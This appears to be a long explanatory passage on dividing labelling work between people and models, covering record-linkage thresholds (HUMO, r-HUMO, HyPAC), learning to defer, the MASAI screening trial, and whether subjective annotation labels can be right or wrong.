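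There is less evidence about curricula that people design themselves. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey of programs that learn from rewards for their actions, describes experiments by Peng and colleagues in which non-experts designed curricula. Agents trained with these curricula did better on the final task than agents trained on it from scratch. But the survey found very little research on how people design curricula.

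### A teacher of facts and a teacher of taste

Machine teaching assumes that the teacher knows the true boundary. Suppose Ruth teaches the shop's model which listings match, and Helen teaches another model her taste in product descriptions.

If Ruth wrongly believes that the cut comes just after pair 250, the model will end up with that cut, as the binary search did when the clerk was consistently mistaken. But her lesson consists of only two labels, so a colleague can expose the mistake by comparing the boxes for pair 251. Finding the right cut would then take a new search.

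Helen's taste has no such outside check. She sets the boundary herself, but she may not know exactly where it lies. In Khan's experiment, each participant's own ratings also set the boundary, and the researchers had no need for participants to agree. Khan and colleagues still allowed for an ambiguous region in which one person's labels could come in mixed order. A participant might call a saucepan graspable and then reject something that she had placed closer to the toothbrush.

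Helen can be inconsistent in the same way. If she prefers description A to B, B to C and C to A, no scoring of the three descriptions fits all her answers, and a learner that eliminates every rule that contradicts an answer will have none left. She may also change her mind as she sees more descriptions, which Simard and colleagues call "concept evolution". In their example, a teacher labels the websites of botanical gardens as pages about gardening and later decides that they aren't.

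They suggest labelling smaller categories from the start, so that the teacher can move all the botanical gardens without relabelling each page. Helen could similarly mark which descriptions mention safety. If she later wants fewer warnings about kettles boiling dry, she can give safety less weight and keep the rest of her work.

The smallest possible training set would probably hide these problems, because it leaves out the extra answers that might conflict. So Helen should judge more pairs than the model needs, repeat some of them a week later, and keep some judgements out of training to use as a test. Ruth's test can use labels from the warehouse, but only Helen can supply the labels for her own test. If her answer to a repeated question changes, someone has to ask her whether she made a mistake or changed her mind.

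### A thousand examples for a language model

Developers do a job like Helen's when they choose examples for fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on a smaller set, often of prompts paired with good responses. The best-known small set is LIMA, from 2023. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues used only 1,000 carefully curated pairs to train a model that followed instructions well. The usual interpretation is that the model had already learned most of what it knew in pretraining, its earlier training on a huge amount of text, and that the 1,000 pairs mainly taught it a style of response.

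The teaching dimension offers an analogy for this. If pretraining has already made most ways of responding unlikely, a few examples may be enough to pick out one of those that remain. The analogy is rough because nobody can list the rules a large language model might adopt.

We can't tell from LIMA's success how much the people who chose the examples contributed. More recent work shows that the choice of data matters, but that a program can make that choice. In 2026, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA used an algorithm to search for a good mixture of pretraining text. Their model, with fewer than a billion parameters, beat comparable models trained on far more unfiltered text.

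*On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) tested ways of picking 40,000 fine-tuning examples from a pool of about 939,000 for a model with seven billion parameters. Selecting by length, a crude rule, competed surprisingly well with more sophisticated methods. This should make one cautious about crediting a designer's judgement for a good result, although 40,000 examples is far more than LIMA's 1,000, and neither 2026 experiment compared an algorithm with a person.

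Small sets don't suit every task either. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that fine-tuning sets typically need to be large. It cites a 2023 study by Chae and Davidson, who trained models to detect whether the writer of a social media post supported or opposed a politician. The models tended to do better with more hand-labelled examples. Perhaps a model can pick up a style from a few good examples but needs many more to learn how a team distinguishes support from neutrality.

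The shop could test Helen's contribution. She writes several thousand descriptions and picks the 1,000 she thinks will be most useful for training. The engineers fine-tune one copy of a language model on those and another on 1,000 drawn at random from all the ones she wrote. Then Helen compares their descriptions of new products without knowing which copy wrote which.

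## Dividing records between people and a model

Even a well-trained model will get some pairs of listings wrong, so a shop that uses workload partitioning must choose which pairs its clerks should decide.

### Merge, keep apart or ask a clerk

In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter of Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics published a theory of record linkage, the job of finding entries in two files that describe the same person. They compared each pair of entries field by field, noted which fields agreed, and calculated a ratio:

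P(this pattern of agreement | same person) / P(this pattern of agreement | different people)

For the shop, if the model number agrees in 90% of matching pairs and 0.1% of non-matching pairs, agreement on it gives a ratio of 900. Fellegi and Sunter's rule classifies pairs with a high ratio as links, pairs with a low ratio as non-links, and those in between as "possible links" for a clerk to review. The user sets the two thresholds by choosing how many false links and false non-links to tolerate. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same error rates leaves fewer pairs for the clerk.

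C. K. Chow reached a similar idea while working on machines that read printed characters. His "reject option" lets a classifier decline to answer when answering would, on average, do more harm than refusing. Suppose a clerk's answer costs the shop 20 cents, a false match costs $10 and a missed duplicate costs $1. If a pair has probability p of being a match, the expected cost is $10 × (1 − p) for merging it and $1 × p for keeping it apart. The shop should therefore merge the pair if p is above 0.98, keep it apart if p is below 0.20, and otherwise pay the clerk to decide.

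This calculation assumes that the clerk is right. It also requires accurate probabilities, which many classifiers don't provide. A model may give a score of 0.98 to pairs that match only 90% of the time.

### How HUMO finds its thresholds

HUMO, a system for matching records, relies on a weaker assumption. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Enabling Quality Control for Entity Resolution*. Users set a minimum for both precision and recall, and HUMO looks for the smallest set of pairs that people must check to meet both.

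HUMO starts by giving every pair a similarity score. For product listings, Chen and colleagues divided the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. They did this for the product name and the description, then took a weighted combination of the two scores. The shop's "Halden kettle, 1.7 L, steel" and "HALDEN stainless jug kettle 1700 ml" share two words out of nine, so their names score only 0.22, although they may well be the same kettle.

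HUMO assumes only that, for any two ranges of scores, the proportion of pairs that match is at least as high in the higher range. Chen and colleagues call this the monotonicity of precision. A score of 0.22 doesn't have to mean a 22% chance of a match. One odd pair of kettles doesn't violate monotonicity, because the assumption applies to groups of pairs.

Two thresholds then divide the pairs into three zones. The model labels everything below the lower threshold "different" and everything above the upper one "same", and people label what lies between. In its simplest version, HUMO finds the thresholds like this:

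1. Set both thresholds to the same middling score, so that the human zone is empty.
2. Raise the upper threshold a little, and have people label the slice of pairs it has just passed.
3. Lower the lower threshold a little, and have people label that slice too.
4. Fix the upper threshold once the precision target is safe, and the lower one once the recall target is safe.
5. Repeat until both are fixed.

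The labelled slices provide evidence about pairs that nobody has checked. If 98% of the pairs in the highest slice of the human zone are matches, monotonicity implies that at least 98% of the pairs above it are too. Likewise, the share of matches among the pairs below the human zone is at most the share in its lowest slice.

Let h be the number of matches people find in their zone. The model accepts A pairs and rejects R pairs. The share of matches is a in the highest slice that people labelled and r in the lowest. Then:

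precision ≥ (h + aA) / (h + A)

recall ≥ (h + aA) / (h + aA + rR)

In both formulas, h + aA is the smallest number of matches the shop can have found. The precision formula divides this by the number of pairs marked "same", and the recall formula divides it by the matches found plus the most that the model can have missed. (Chen and colleagues also print a more general precision formula whose denominator includes every pair in the human zone. That would count pairs as positives even after people had marked them "different".)

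### An example with 10,000 pairs

Suppose the shop has 10,000 pairs to sort, and the clerks end up with 1,000. They find 98 matches among the 100 most similar pairs in their zone and one match among the 500 least similar. This gives a = 0.98 and r = 0.002.

| Similarity | Pairs | Matches | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | At most 16 | The model, which says "different" |
| Middle | 1,000 | 400 | The clerks |
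| High | 1,000 | At least 980 | The model, which says "same" |

If the clerks make no mistakes, precision is at least (400 + 980) / (400 + 1,000), or 0.986. Recall is at least 1,380 / 1,396, or 0.989.

Now suppose the clerks correctly judge 95% of matching pairs and 95% of non-matching pairs. They find 380 of the 400 matches and wrongly mark 30 of the other 600 pairs as matches. With the same counts in the other two zones, precision falls to 1,360 / 1,410, or 0.965, and recall to 1,360 / 1,396, or 0.974, which are still good results for a day spent reviewing a tenth of the pairs.

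But this calculation assumes that the thresholds were set using error-free labels. If the same clerks also label the pairs used to set the thresholds, their errors matter much more. The lowest 500 pairs contain only one real match, but clerks who wrongly say "same" 5% of the time would report about 26. If the shop believed them, it would conclude that over 400 of the 8,000 rejected pairs might be matches and that recall might be as low as 0.76, so HUMO would keep lowering the threshold.

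With a target of 0.9 for both measures, it would stop only after the clerks had labelled roughly 4,500 more pairs, nearly all of them different products. The clerks would wrongly mark about 225 of these pairs as matches, which would lower the true precision to about 0.83, although the shop would estimate it at about 0.96.

This happens because Chen and colleagues assume that people do better than the machine, so that a larger human zone improves the result. But among the least similar pairs, a model that says "different" every time is right 99.8% of the time, and no ordinary clerk can match that. Chen and colleagues say that HUMO's bounds can allow for human error if the user knows how accurate the human labels are. The shop could also ask several clerks about each apparent match in this zone, which would help as long as they don't all make the same mistake.

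### What HUMO saved in tests

Chen and colleagues tested HUMO on matching academic publications across two databases (DBLP-Scholar) and products across two online shops (Abt-Buy). The simplest search was wasteful because the slice next to a threshold is usually a poor guide to pairs far beyond it. They therefore added a version in which people label random samples from across the range of scores and HUMO fits a smooth curve to the share of matches. A hybrid version uses whichever of the two estimates is tighter.

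With a target of 0.9 for both precision and recall, the hybrid needed people to label 7.3% of the pairs in DBLP-Scholar and 11.8% in Abt-Buy. It exceeded both targets, with average precision above 0.99 and recall of 0.93 on Abt-Buy. An ordinary classifier that Chen and colleagues ran for comparison reached only 0.47 precision and 0.35 recall on that dataset.

The work is heavier than the percentages suggest. On Abt-Buy, 11.8% is about 37,000 pairs, or 34 judgements for each of the 1,081 products listed by one of the two shops. A person with a good search tool might well finish sooner by looking up each product in the other shop's catalogue.

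Whenever HUMO required a manual check in these experiments, the program looked up the stored correct label instead of asking a person, so the results show how much work perfect annotators would have to do. Chen and colleagues also generated artificial data in which the share of matches fluctuated too much for monotonicity to hold. The simplest version of HUMO and the hybrid version missed the precision target on these data, but the version based purely on sampling met it.

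### Checking the riskiest pairs first

HUMO treats pairs with similar scores alike, even when some are much more likely to be mislabeled. A steel kettle and its spare lid may get the same score as two listings for one toaster. *r-HUMO* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) keeps HUMO's targets but has people check the riskiest pairs first.

r-HUMO learns what makes a pair risky from the labels people have already given. It notes which words appear in both listings and which appear in only one, and works out how often pairs with each feature turned out to match. If pairs with "lid" in only one listing almost never match, the next kettle and lid can safely stay in the "different" pile. A shared model number, on the other hand, is a reason to check a pair that the model has rejected.

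r-HUMO combines these features into an estimated probability of a match, with a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. It then borrows a formula from investment, conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases. Suppose the model has rejected two pairs that each have an estimated 30% chance of matching, one with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the other with 20. Averaged over the worst fifth of cases, the chance that the model is wrong is about 37% for one and 58% for the other. People see the more uncertain pair first, and r-HUMO updates the estimates as they answer.

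At the same 0.9 targets, this cut the human zone from 1,255 pairs to 538 on DBLP-Scholar and from 13,495 to 10,662 on Abt-Buy. These figures exclude the randomly sampled pairs that people also label, almost 5% of each dataset. With those included, the total work fell by about 12% on DBLP-Scholar and 10% on Abt-Buy. On a third dataset, of songs, the human zone shrank by only 2%. The experiments again used stored correct labels in place of human answers.

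Hou and colleagues also ran both systems with the exact share of matches in every slice, information no real user would have. r-HUMO then needed only 4,045 pairs in the human zone on Abt-Buy. Much of the remaining work therefore seems to come from uncertainty about the easy zones, where people have to keep checking until the bounds are safe.

The shop may instead have a fixed budget, such as 500 answers a week. For that case, the HUMO group proposed using every answer to check the pairs most likely to be wrong (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2018, *Improving Machine-based Entity Resolution with Limited Human Effort*). After the early rounds, this gave considerably better results than active learning, because more training labels soon made little difference to the model.

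Having people label some records and a model label the rest can save money. *MCAL* (Qiu, Chintalapudi and Govindan, 2023) used human labels to train a classifier that then labelled part of the dataset. In some cases the total cost, including training, was a sixth of the cost of having people label everything.

### Training on the clerk's mistakes

Chow's rule depends only on how unsure the model is, not on what the clerk knows. Suppose the model is 70% sure about a pair of phone cases and 90% sure about a pair of kettles. The rule would send the clerk the phone cases first. But if she is right about 60% of phone cases and 98% of kettles, the shop should give her the kettles and let the model decide the phone cases.

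Learning to defer addresses this by training on the person's errors as well as the model's. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a classifier one extra output, "defer", alongside the usual labels. Each training record has a true label y and the answer m that the person gave. The model learns by minimising

−log P(y) − [m = y] log P(defer)

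where [m = y] is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. The left-hand term is small when the model gives a high probability to the true label. The other term makes it worthwhile to defer, but only on records that the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a model that minimises this loss fully will defer exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the model's own best answer.

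To train such a model, the shop needs the clerk's answers to a broad range of pairs, including ones she would normally not see, and the true labels from another source. If she leaves, the "defer" output will still be based on her answers. In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag avoided these problems by simulating an expert who knew some classes of image perfectly and guessed at the others, but a real clerk's knowledge does not divide so neatly.

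### A guarantee for records that haven't arrived yet

HUMO works on a fixed batch of pairs, but a shop that receives new listings every day would like to choose its thresholds once and know how well they will work on later listings. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers such a guarantee for three sources of labels: a fast language model, a slower "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering, and a person.

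HyPAC gives each record an uncertainty score, usually based on the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Records scoring below the lower of two thresholds go to the fast model, those between the thresholds go to the reasoning model, and those above the higher one go to a person. To choose the thresholds, HyPAC uses a calibration sample in which people have labelled most of the records. It calculates the error rate each pair of thresholds would have produced on the sample, adds a safety margin, and discards any pair whose total is over the limit. It then picks the cheapest remaining pair.

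Suppose the shop's limit is 5% and it has 400 fully labelled calibration pairs. If some choice of thresholds would have made 12 mistakes, the error rate is 3%, and the usual margin for 95% confidence is about 1.4 percentage points. The total is 4.4%, which is within the limit. With 16 mistakes, the observed error rate is 4% but the total is about 5.6%, so HyPAC would reject the choice.

This "probably approximately correct" guarantee means that, for at least 95% of the calibration samples the shop might have drawn, the chosen thresholds have an expected error rate of at most 5% on new records. It assumes that new records come from the same distribution as the sample and that the person's label is correct. The proof by Zeng and colleagues also assumes that the reasoning model does at least as well as the fast one at every level of uncertainty. The margin in the example is an approximation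 that works best with large samples, although Zeng and colleagues provide stricter alternatives. The 5% is an average over all records, so all the errors could fall on phone cases.

Zeng and colleagues report that HyPAC cut annotation cost by 78.51% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, using two small Qwen models and a 5% limit on errors. They measured cost in tokens, the chunks of text a model produces, and counted each expert answer as 32,768 tokens, the most a model could produce. The saving covers only the test problems and excludes the cost of having people label the calibration sample. Savings on four other benchmarks ranged from 46% to 86%. The method probably saves money, but a business would have to use its own annotators' wages to find out how much.

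The assumption that a model does better with reasoning can fail in practice. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system at the furniture retailer Wayfair that checks whether a photograph can serve as a product's main image. The system can use a Gemini model with reasoning off, use the same model with reasoning on, or send the image to a person. Among the images it sent to people, the model was right 39.7% of the time without reasoning and 33.8% of the time with it. The router therefore predicts separately whether each version will succeed, and looks for images that both are likely to get wrong.

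### When two models agree

The shop could also run two different models and send a pair to a clerk only when they disagree. Yi (2026) used this approach in *Double Triangle Annotation* to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two models read each field, such as a doctor's name or address, and a person settled any difference. The models agreed on over 85% of 13,595 fields, and the system accepted those without a human check.

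The argument for trusting agreement between two models is that they rarely make the same mistake. If one is wrong 8.7% of the time and the other 4.4%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong less than 0.4% of the time. Yi paired models from different companies to make independent errors more plausible.

The errors of Wayfair's two versions were far from independent, as one might expect from a single model. The versions failed on 32.0% and 30.7% of the test images, so both would have failed on about 10% if their errors were independent, but both failed on 20.9%. Agreement is also weaker evidence for the shop's question than for Yi's, because two models that are both wrong about "same or different" must give the same answer, while two that misread an address will probably misread it differently.

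People's work needs checking too. In Yi's small controlled test, one of the two people who settled disagreements accidentally left every field of an entry blank. In Yi's design, a second team of two models and a person processes the same page, and an expert reviews any differences between the teams, so the expert has a good chance of catching such a mistake.

### A trial in breast-cancer screening

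The tests of HUMO, r-HUMO and HyPAC took human labels from a file, whereas the MASAI trial in Sweden had radiologists read the mammograms of actual patients and later checked for cancers that screening had missed. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for the higher scores the program also marked suspicious areas.

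According to the trial's 2025 report on workload and detection, radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The rate of false alarms was almost the same, at 1.5% and 1.4%.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, because finding more cancers doesn't prove that a screening programme misses fewer. Jessie Gommers, Veronica Hernström and colleagues published these results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which showed that AI-supported reading was not worse by the trial's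 20% margin but did not establish that it was better on this measure. Sensitivity, the medical name for recall, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The improvement in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because any cancer found at screening counts as a success. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the other additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Distinguishing between these cases will require longer follow-up.

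MASAI is strong evidence that a model can help decide how much human attention an examination gets. It isn't evidence for letting the model clear women on its own, because a radiologist read every mammogram. It also can't separate the effect of allocating radiologists' attention from the effect of marking the images. Some of the additional cancers may have been found because of the marks, which would have helped even if two radiologists had still read every mammogram.

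### Do people do better on the records they get?

Like active learning, a partition sends people the records that are hardest for the model, and these are often hard for people too. A blurred photograph or a description that omits the capacity is unclear to a clerk as well. In the 10,000-pair example, clerks who are 95% accurate overall might be only 80% accurate on the 1,000 pairs they receive. Precision would then be 0.903 and recall 0.931, so the shop would barely meet a target of 0.9.

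Few studies of partitioning measure how accurate people are on the records they receive. Wayfair's router sent 21.7% of the test images to people and reached an accuracy of 82.8%, but Lyu and colleagues counted every reviewed image as correct. Both versions of the model had failed on 50.8% of those images, and their shared failures were concentrated in rules that call for judgement, such as whether the product is the image's main focus. If reviewers were right about 80% of the images they received, overall accuracy would be about 78.5%. A selector that always chose the better of the two automated answers, without human review, would have scored 79.1%.

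For some records, it would be better to look for more information than to ask another person. If two clerks disagree about the steel and brushed-steel kettles, the shop can send someone to the warehouse or email the manufacturer. This takes more work than clicking an answer, so it makes sense only after the partition has reduced the number of records to a manageable level.

The mix of records also affects how well people review them. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in a set of test cases added to ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. They missed about 12% when they read the same cases in a batch where half the cases had cancer. People seem to look less carefully, or need stronger evidence, when they expect to find nothing.

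Partitioning can help with this. About 14% of all the pairs in the example are matches, but 40% of the clerks' pairs are, so "same" is never a surprising answer. Partitioning makes the problem worse if the shop asks a clerk to check the model's decisions. Only one in 500 of the 8,000 rejected pairs is a match, so someone who reviews them will probably miss some of the matches.

People who see only difficult cases may also get out of practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators who take over only when a machine fails need unusual skill but no longer do the routine work that would maintain it. The shop could mix some ordinary pairs with known answers into the clerks' queue, both to keep them familiar with normal listings and to notice early if their work deteriorated. Their score on these pairs would overstate their accuracy on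 the hard ones, so the shop would also need to check a sample of the hard pairs against the boxes.

### When the listings change

Thresholds can stop working when the data changes. Suppose a supplier starts adding the same long paragraph about its warranty to every listing. Different products now share dozens of words, so their similarity scores rise, and many pairs cross the upper threshold, above which the model merges them automatically. No clerk sees these pairs, because clerks review only the uncertain ones. The same change would undermine HyPAC's guarantee, since the new listings no longer resemble the calibration sample.

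The usual safeguard is for people to check a random sample of the records that the model decides alone. Yi's system includes a similar check on fields where the models agree. Sampling works well for the 1,000 accepted pairs, because if a tenth of them become wrong, a sample of 50 should contain about five errors.

Missed matches among the rejected pairs are much harder to monitor. If a clerk checks 300 of the 8,000 and finds no matches, the shop can't rule out with 95% confidence that nearly 80 were missed. To confirm the original limit of 16, she would have to check about 1,300 pairs and find no matches, which is more pairs than the partition originally gave the clerks.

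## When a label can be right or wrong

The shop can check a clerk's answers against the boxes, but not her opinion of a product description. Saghafian and Idan turn this contrast into a general argument about what people contribute to machine learning. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Designers who treat a person as an oracle assume that her answers always match an objective truth.
2. A person's preferences, opinions and intuitive decisions come from her own judgement, which is subjective.
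3. A model should therefore not treat them as ground-truth labels.

Saghafian and Idan state steps 1 and 2 almost in these words. They imply step 3 by contrasting "inherently subjective" input with ground-truth labels.

### An intuition can still be wrong

Step 1 fairly describes most of the methods covered so far. Proactive learning allows for a clerk who makes mistakes, but its designers still assume that there is a correct answer, and the argument depends much more on that assumption than on the clerk's reliability.

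Step 2 is harder to accept, because a judgement can be entirely personal in origin and still be right or wrong. A radiologist may feel uneasy about a shadow on a mammogram without being able to say why, and a biopsy can prove her unease mistaken. Saghafian and Idan's own account of intuition supports this objection. They follow Herbert Simon and Daniel Kahneman in treating intuition as unconscious pattern recognition. They say that people can trust it only in a stable environment where they have had plenty of practice and reliable feedback, which has to include being told when they were wrong.

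One example is a project with the Mayo Clinic that aimed to reduce the risk of transplant patients returning to hospital. A model that used experts' intuition did best, an algorithm alone came second, and the human experts came last. Such a ranking is possible only if the experts' judgements can be checked against a standard.

There are two different reasons not to call someone's answer the ground truth. A doctor's forecast may be wrong, so it makes sense to treat it as evidence and give it more weight if her forecasts are usually right. Saghafian and Idan describe a method that does roughly this, by adding a prediction of the expert's opinion to a model's other inputs and limiting that prediction's influence. But when Helen teaches a model her taste in product descriptions, the shop can't weight her liking for short ones by how often she is right, because a colleague who likes long ones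 may not be mistaken either. The word "subjective" covers both cases, so it is clearer to ask whether two people can give different answers without either being wrong.

### Disagreement without a mistake

Philosophers call a disagreement faultless when one person believes a claim p, another believes not-p, and neither has made a mistake (Kölbel 2003, *Faultless Disagreement*). In Kölbel's example, Olivia thinks that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the paintings and have thought about them carefully, and it seems that neither would improve her beliefs by changing her mind. But if two people disagree about how many chairs are in a room, at least one of them has miscounted.

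Kölbel claims that disagreements about taste can be faultless, but not that they all are. Any particular one may still come from a mistake. Someone may call one film star prettier than another because he has forgotten what the other looked like. In the shop, a clerk may reject the short description because she overlooked the "1.7 L" and thinks it leaves out the capacity.

The main objection is a short proof that faultless disagreement can't happen. Suppose Helen believes that the short description is better, and her colleague Tom believes that it isn't. Either it is better, and Tom believes something untrue, or it isn't, and Helen does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake. The same argument applies to any claim. Baghramian and Carter (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism*, report a related objection. People who disagree normally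 find fault with each other's views, so it is unclear in what sense they still disagree if both could be right.

One response is to accept the proof and say that either Helen or Tom is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Kölbel replies that this doesn't explain why people who disagree about the number of chairs assume that someone has miscounted and count again, while people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't assume that anyone has made a mistake. Another response is that Helen and Tom both reasoned perfectly, but one of them still formed a false belief. Kölbel finds this puzzling, since a method hardly seems flawless if it leads a careful, fully informed person to a false belief.

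His own solution is to change the principle about mistakes, so that it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true from one's own perspective. "The short description is better" can be true from Helen's perspective and false from Tom's, so neither has made a mistake. The change doesn't make every count of the chairs correct, because anyone who has learned to count knows that two different answers can't both be right.

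The philosopher John MacFarlane thinks that this doesn't preserve enough of the disagreement, because Helen should be able to think Tom is wrong. In *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism* (2021), a reply to two critics, he argues that the accuracy of a claim about taste depends on who is assessing it. Helen can then call Tom's opinion inaccurate by her taste and still accept that his own taste entitled him to state it. MacFarlane grants that this is a weaker disagreement than one about the age of the earth. He sees that as an advantage, because new facts can settle the age of the earth, while people who disagree about taste have to cultivate their tastes.

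*Disagreement Relativism and Doxastic Revision* (2014) raises the further doubt that faultless disagreement may not really be disagreement, since it never gives people a reason to change their minds, as disagreement sometimes does. Whether or not this refutes relativism, it suggests a practical test for annotation. If Ruth, who teaches the matching model, hears that a colleague labelled a pair differently, she has a reason to check the boxes. If Helen hears that Tom prefers the long description, she might reread both in case she missed something, but after that his preference gives her no reason to give up hers.

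An annotation project doesn't have to choose among these theories, because even someone who insists that Helen or Tom must be wrong can't say which label to correct. For practical purposes, a question has a right answer if, when two people answer it differently, at least one of them must have made a mistake. A label that departs from an applicable standard is then a label error. Where more than one answer is acceptable, the difference between annotators is human label variation, a term that Barbara Plank used in 2022. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) that she avoided "disagreement" because it could imply that at least one person is wrong.

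### Eight questions, from kettles to personal taste

Many of the questions that annotators answer fall somewhere between counting chairs and tasting sardines.

| Question | What could show that an answer is wrong | Can two careful annotators differ without a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Do these listings show the same kettle? | The model numbers on the boxes | No |
| Is a refurbished phone the same product as a new one? | The shop's rule, if it has one | Yes, until there is a rule |
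| Is this tumour malignant? | A biopsy | No |
| Does this patient have major depression? | Published criteria, applied to her symptoms | Sometimes, where the criteria leave room for judgement |
| Is "steel" in "steel kettle" a noun or an adjective? | The project's tagging manual | Yes, where the manual is silent |
| Is this comment toxic? | Missing context, or a written policy | Often, though philosophers would dispute some cases |
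| Which description is better? | Sales figures, if "better" means "sells more" | Yes, if it means "nicer to read" |
| Do I like it? | Little except the annotator's own second thoughts | They are not disagreeing |

The clerks can't settle the question about the phone by looking at the boxes. Two clerks may agree about its model number, its new battery and the scratch on its case, and still answer differently because one is thinking of customers who compare specifications and the other of customers who expect an unopened box. If the manager decides that refurbished phones get their own listings, that decision gives the question a right answer without any new information about phones.

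Somebody has to interpret a biopsy, so it isn't quite the medical equivalent of the box. If several pathologists agree that a sample shows invasive cancer, their consensus is evidence, but they could all be wrong, because whether the patient has the disease doesn't depend on their opinion. When cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous, the experts' consensus may partly determine where the category "abnormal" begins.

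Psychiatric diagnoses depend much more on consensus. The American diagnostic manual requires at least five of nine listed symptoms over two weeks for major depression. Until 2013, it also ruled out the diagnosis in the first two months after the death of a loved one unless the symptoms were particularly severe. The 2013 edition dropped this exception, so a recent widow could have the disorder under the new edition but not the previous one. A doctor can still make a mistake under either edition by miscounting her symptoms.

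Grammatical labels also depend on conventions. In "steel kettle", "steel" describes the kettle, as an adjective would, but it also names a material, and a manual can settle the matter with a rule that every such word is a noun. Khurana and colleagues give a similar example from labelling names. Annotators may mark "Berlin" in "Berlin decided" as a place or as an organisation unless someone has told them what to do when a city stands for a government. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, notes that people disagree even about parts of speech and medical diagnoses, and takes this as a sign that ground truth is less stable than researchers have assumed. That may be right about "steel", but it doesn't follow for invasive cancer, because disagreement among pathologists doesn't change whether a tumour is invasive.

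Toxic comments are the hardest cases in which to decide whether a label can be right or wrong. Khurana and colleagues separate two reasons why people judge them differently. A comment is ambiguous if it lacks information that readers need. For example, a slur may be an insult from an outsider but friendly among members of the group it once targeted, so annotators have to know who wrote it. A comment is "polyphonic" if people understand it in the same way but have different, equally valid views of it. People agree on what "I hate boomers" means, for instance, but differ over whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. More context would resolve the first kind of disagreement but not the second. Some comments have both problems, such as "Wow, they are such a great community", which may be sarcastic and, if so, may or may not be serious. Khurana and colleagues examined 64 papers and concluded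 that researchers still pay too little attention to this distinction.

They use "monophonic" for the opposite of polyphonic, and define it both as unanimity and as having a single valid answer. But people can agree even when there is no single valid answer. Six clerks may all like a description, for example, but a seventh who dislikes it hasn't made a mistake. People can also agree on a wrong answer, as when six clerks all think that two kettles are identical and the manufacturer can show that they aren't.

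Disagreement about whether a comment is toxic may differ from disagreement about food. Baghramian and Carter cite Ralph Wedgwood's suggestion that moral disagreements can involve an inexcusable irrationality that disagreements about food do not. If "toxic" expresses a moral judgement, someone who sees nothing wrong with a vicious racial insult may be making a moral mistake, which is worse than having an unusual taste. Philosophers haven't settled whether moral disagreement can be faultless, and an annotation project won't settle it either, but it can ask a narrower question, such as "does this break our rules?" or "would this make you leave the conversation?"

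The question "Which description is better?" also needs narrowing, because the clerk can't tell whether the shop means "which will sell more kettles?" or "which would you rather read?" An answer to the first question is a forecast that may turn out wrong, and the shop can check it by showing each version to half its customers and counting the sales. Sales figures are irrelevant to the second question.

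When Helen says "I like it" and Tom says "I don't", both statements can be true, because each is talking about their own preference.

### "Did annotator 17 find this offensive?"

One objection to the distinction between ground truth and preference is that any subjective label becomes factual if the database stores it as a statement about the person who gave it. For example, whether annotator 17 found a comment offensive is a fact about annotator 17, so she is a source of ground truth about her own reaction.

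Some philosophers think that people's ordinary statements about taste already work like this. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, objects that this makes their disagreements disappear. If "apples are delicious" only meant "apples taste good to me", someone who asserted it and someone who denied it would disagree no more than two people who said "My name is John" and "My name is not John". Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, argues that the rival theories don't solve this problem either. But a database doesn't have to capture everything people mean. A project that collects opinions should usually store each one as a true record of who gave which answer, such as "Annotator 17 answered 'offensive'".

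The objection is right that indexed labels are factual, but it matters whose answer counts and whether one annotator can replace another. The ordinary oracle's function, f(x), depends only on the record x, while the indexed version, g(x, a), gives the correct answer for record x and annotator a. If a question has one right answer for everybody, g(x, a) is the same for every a, and any competent annotator can replace any other. If it is a matter of taste, g(x, 17) and g(x, 18) may differ, so annotator 18's answer can't be used to check annotator 17's.

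With 1,000 comments and 200 annotators, f has 1,000 values to find and g has 200,000. Suppose 70% of the annotators find a certain comment offensive. If the project picks two annotators at random and uses one's answer in place of the other's, it will be wrong about 42% of the time, even though both reported their own reactions correctly.

Annotator 17 can still get her own answer wrong by misreading the comment or clicking the wrong button. Her label then differs from g(x, 17). A colleague may suspect the mistake, but usually only she can confirm it.

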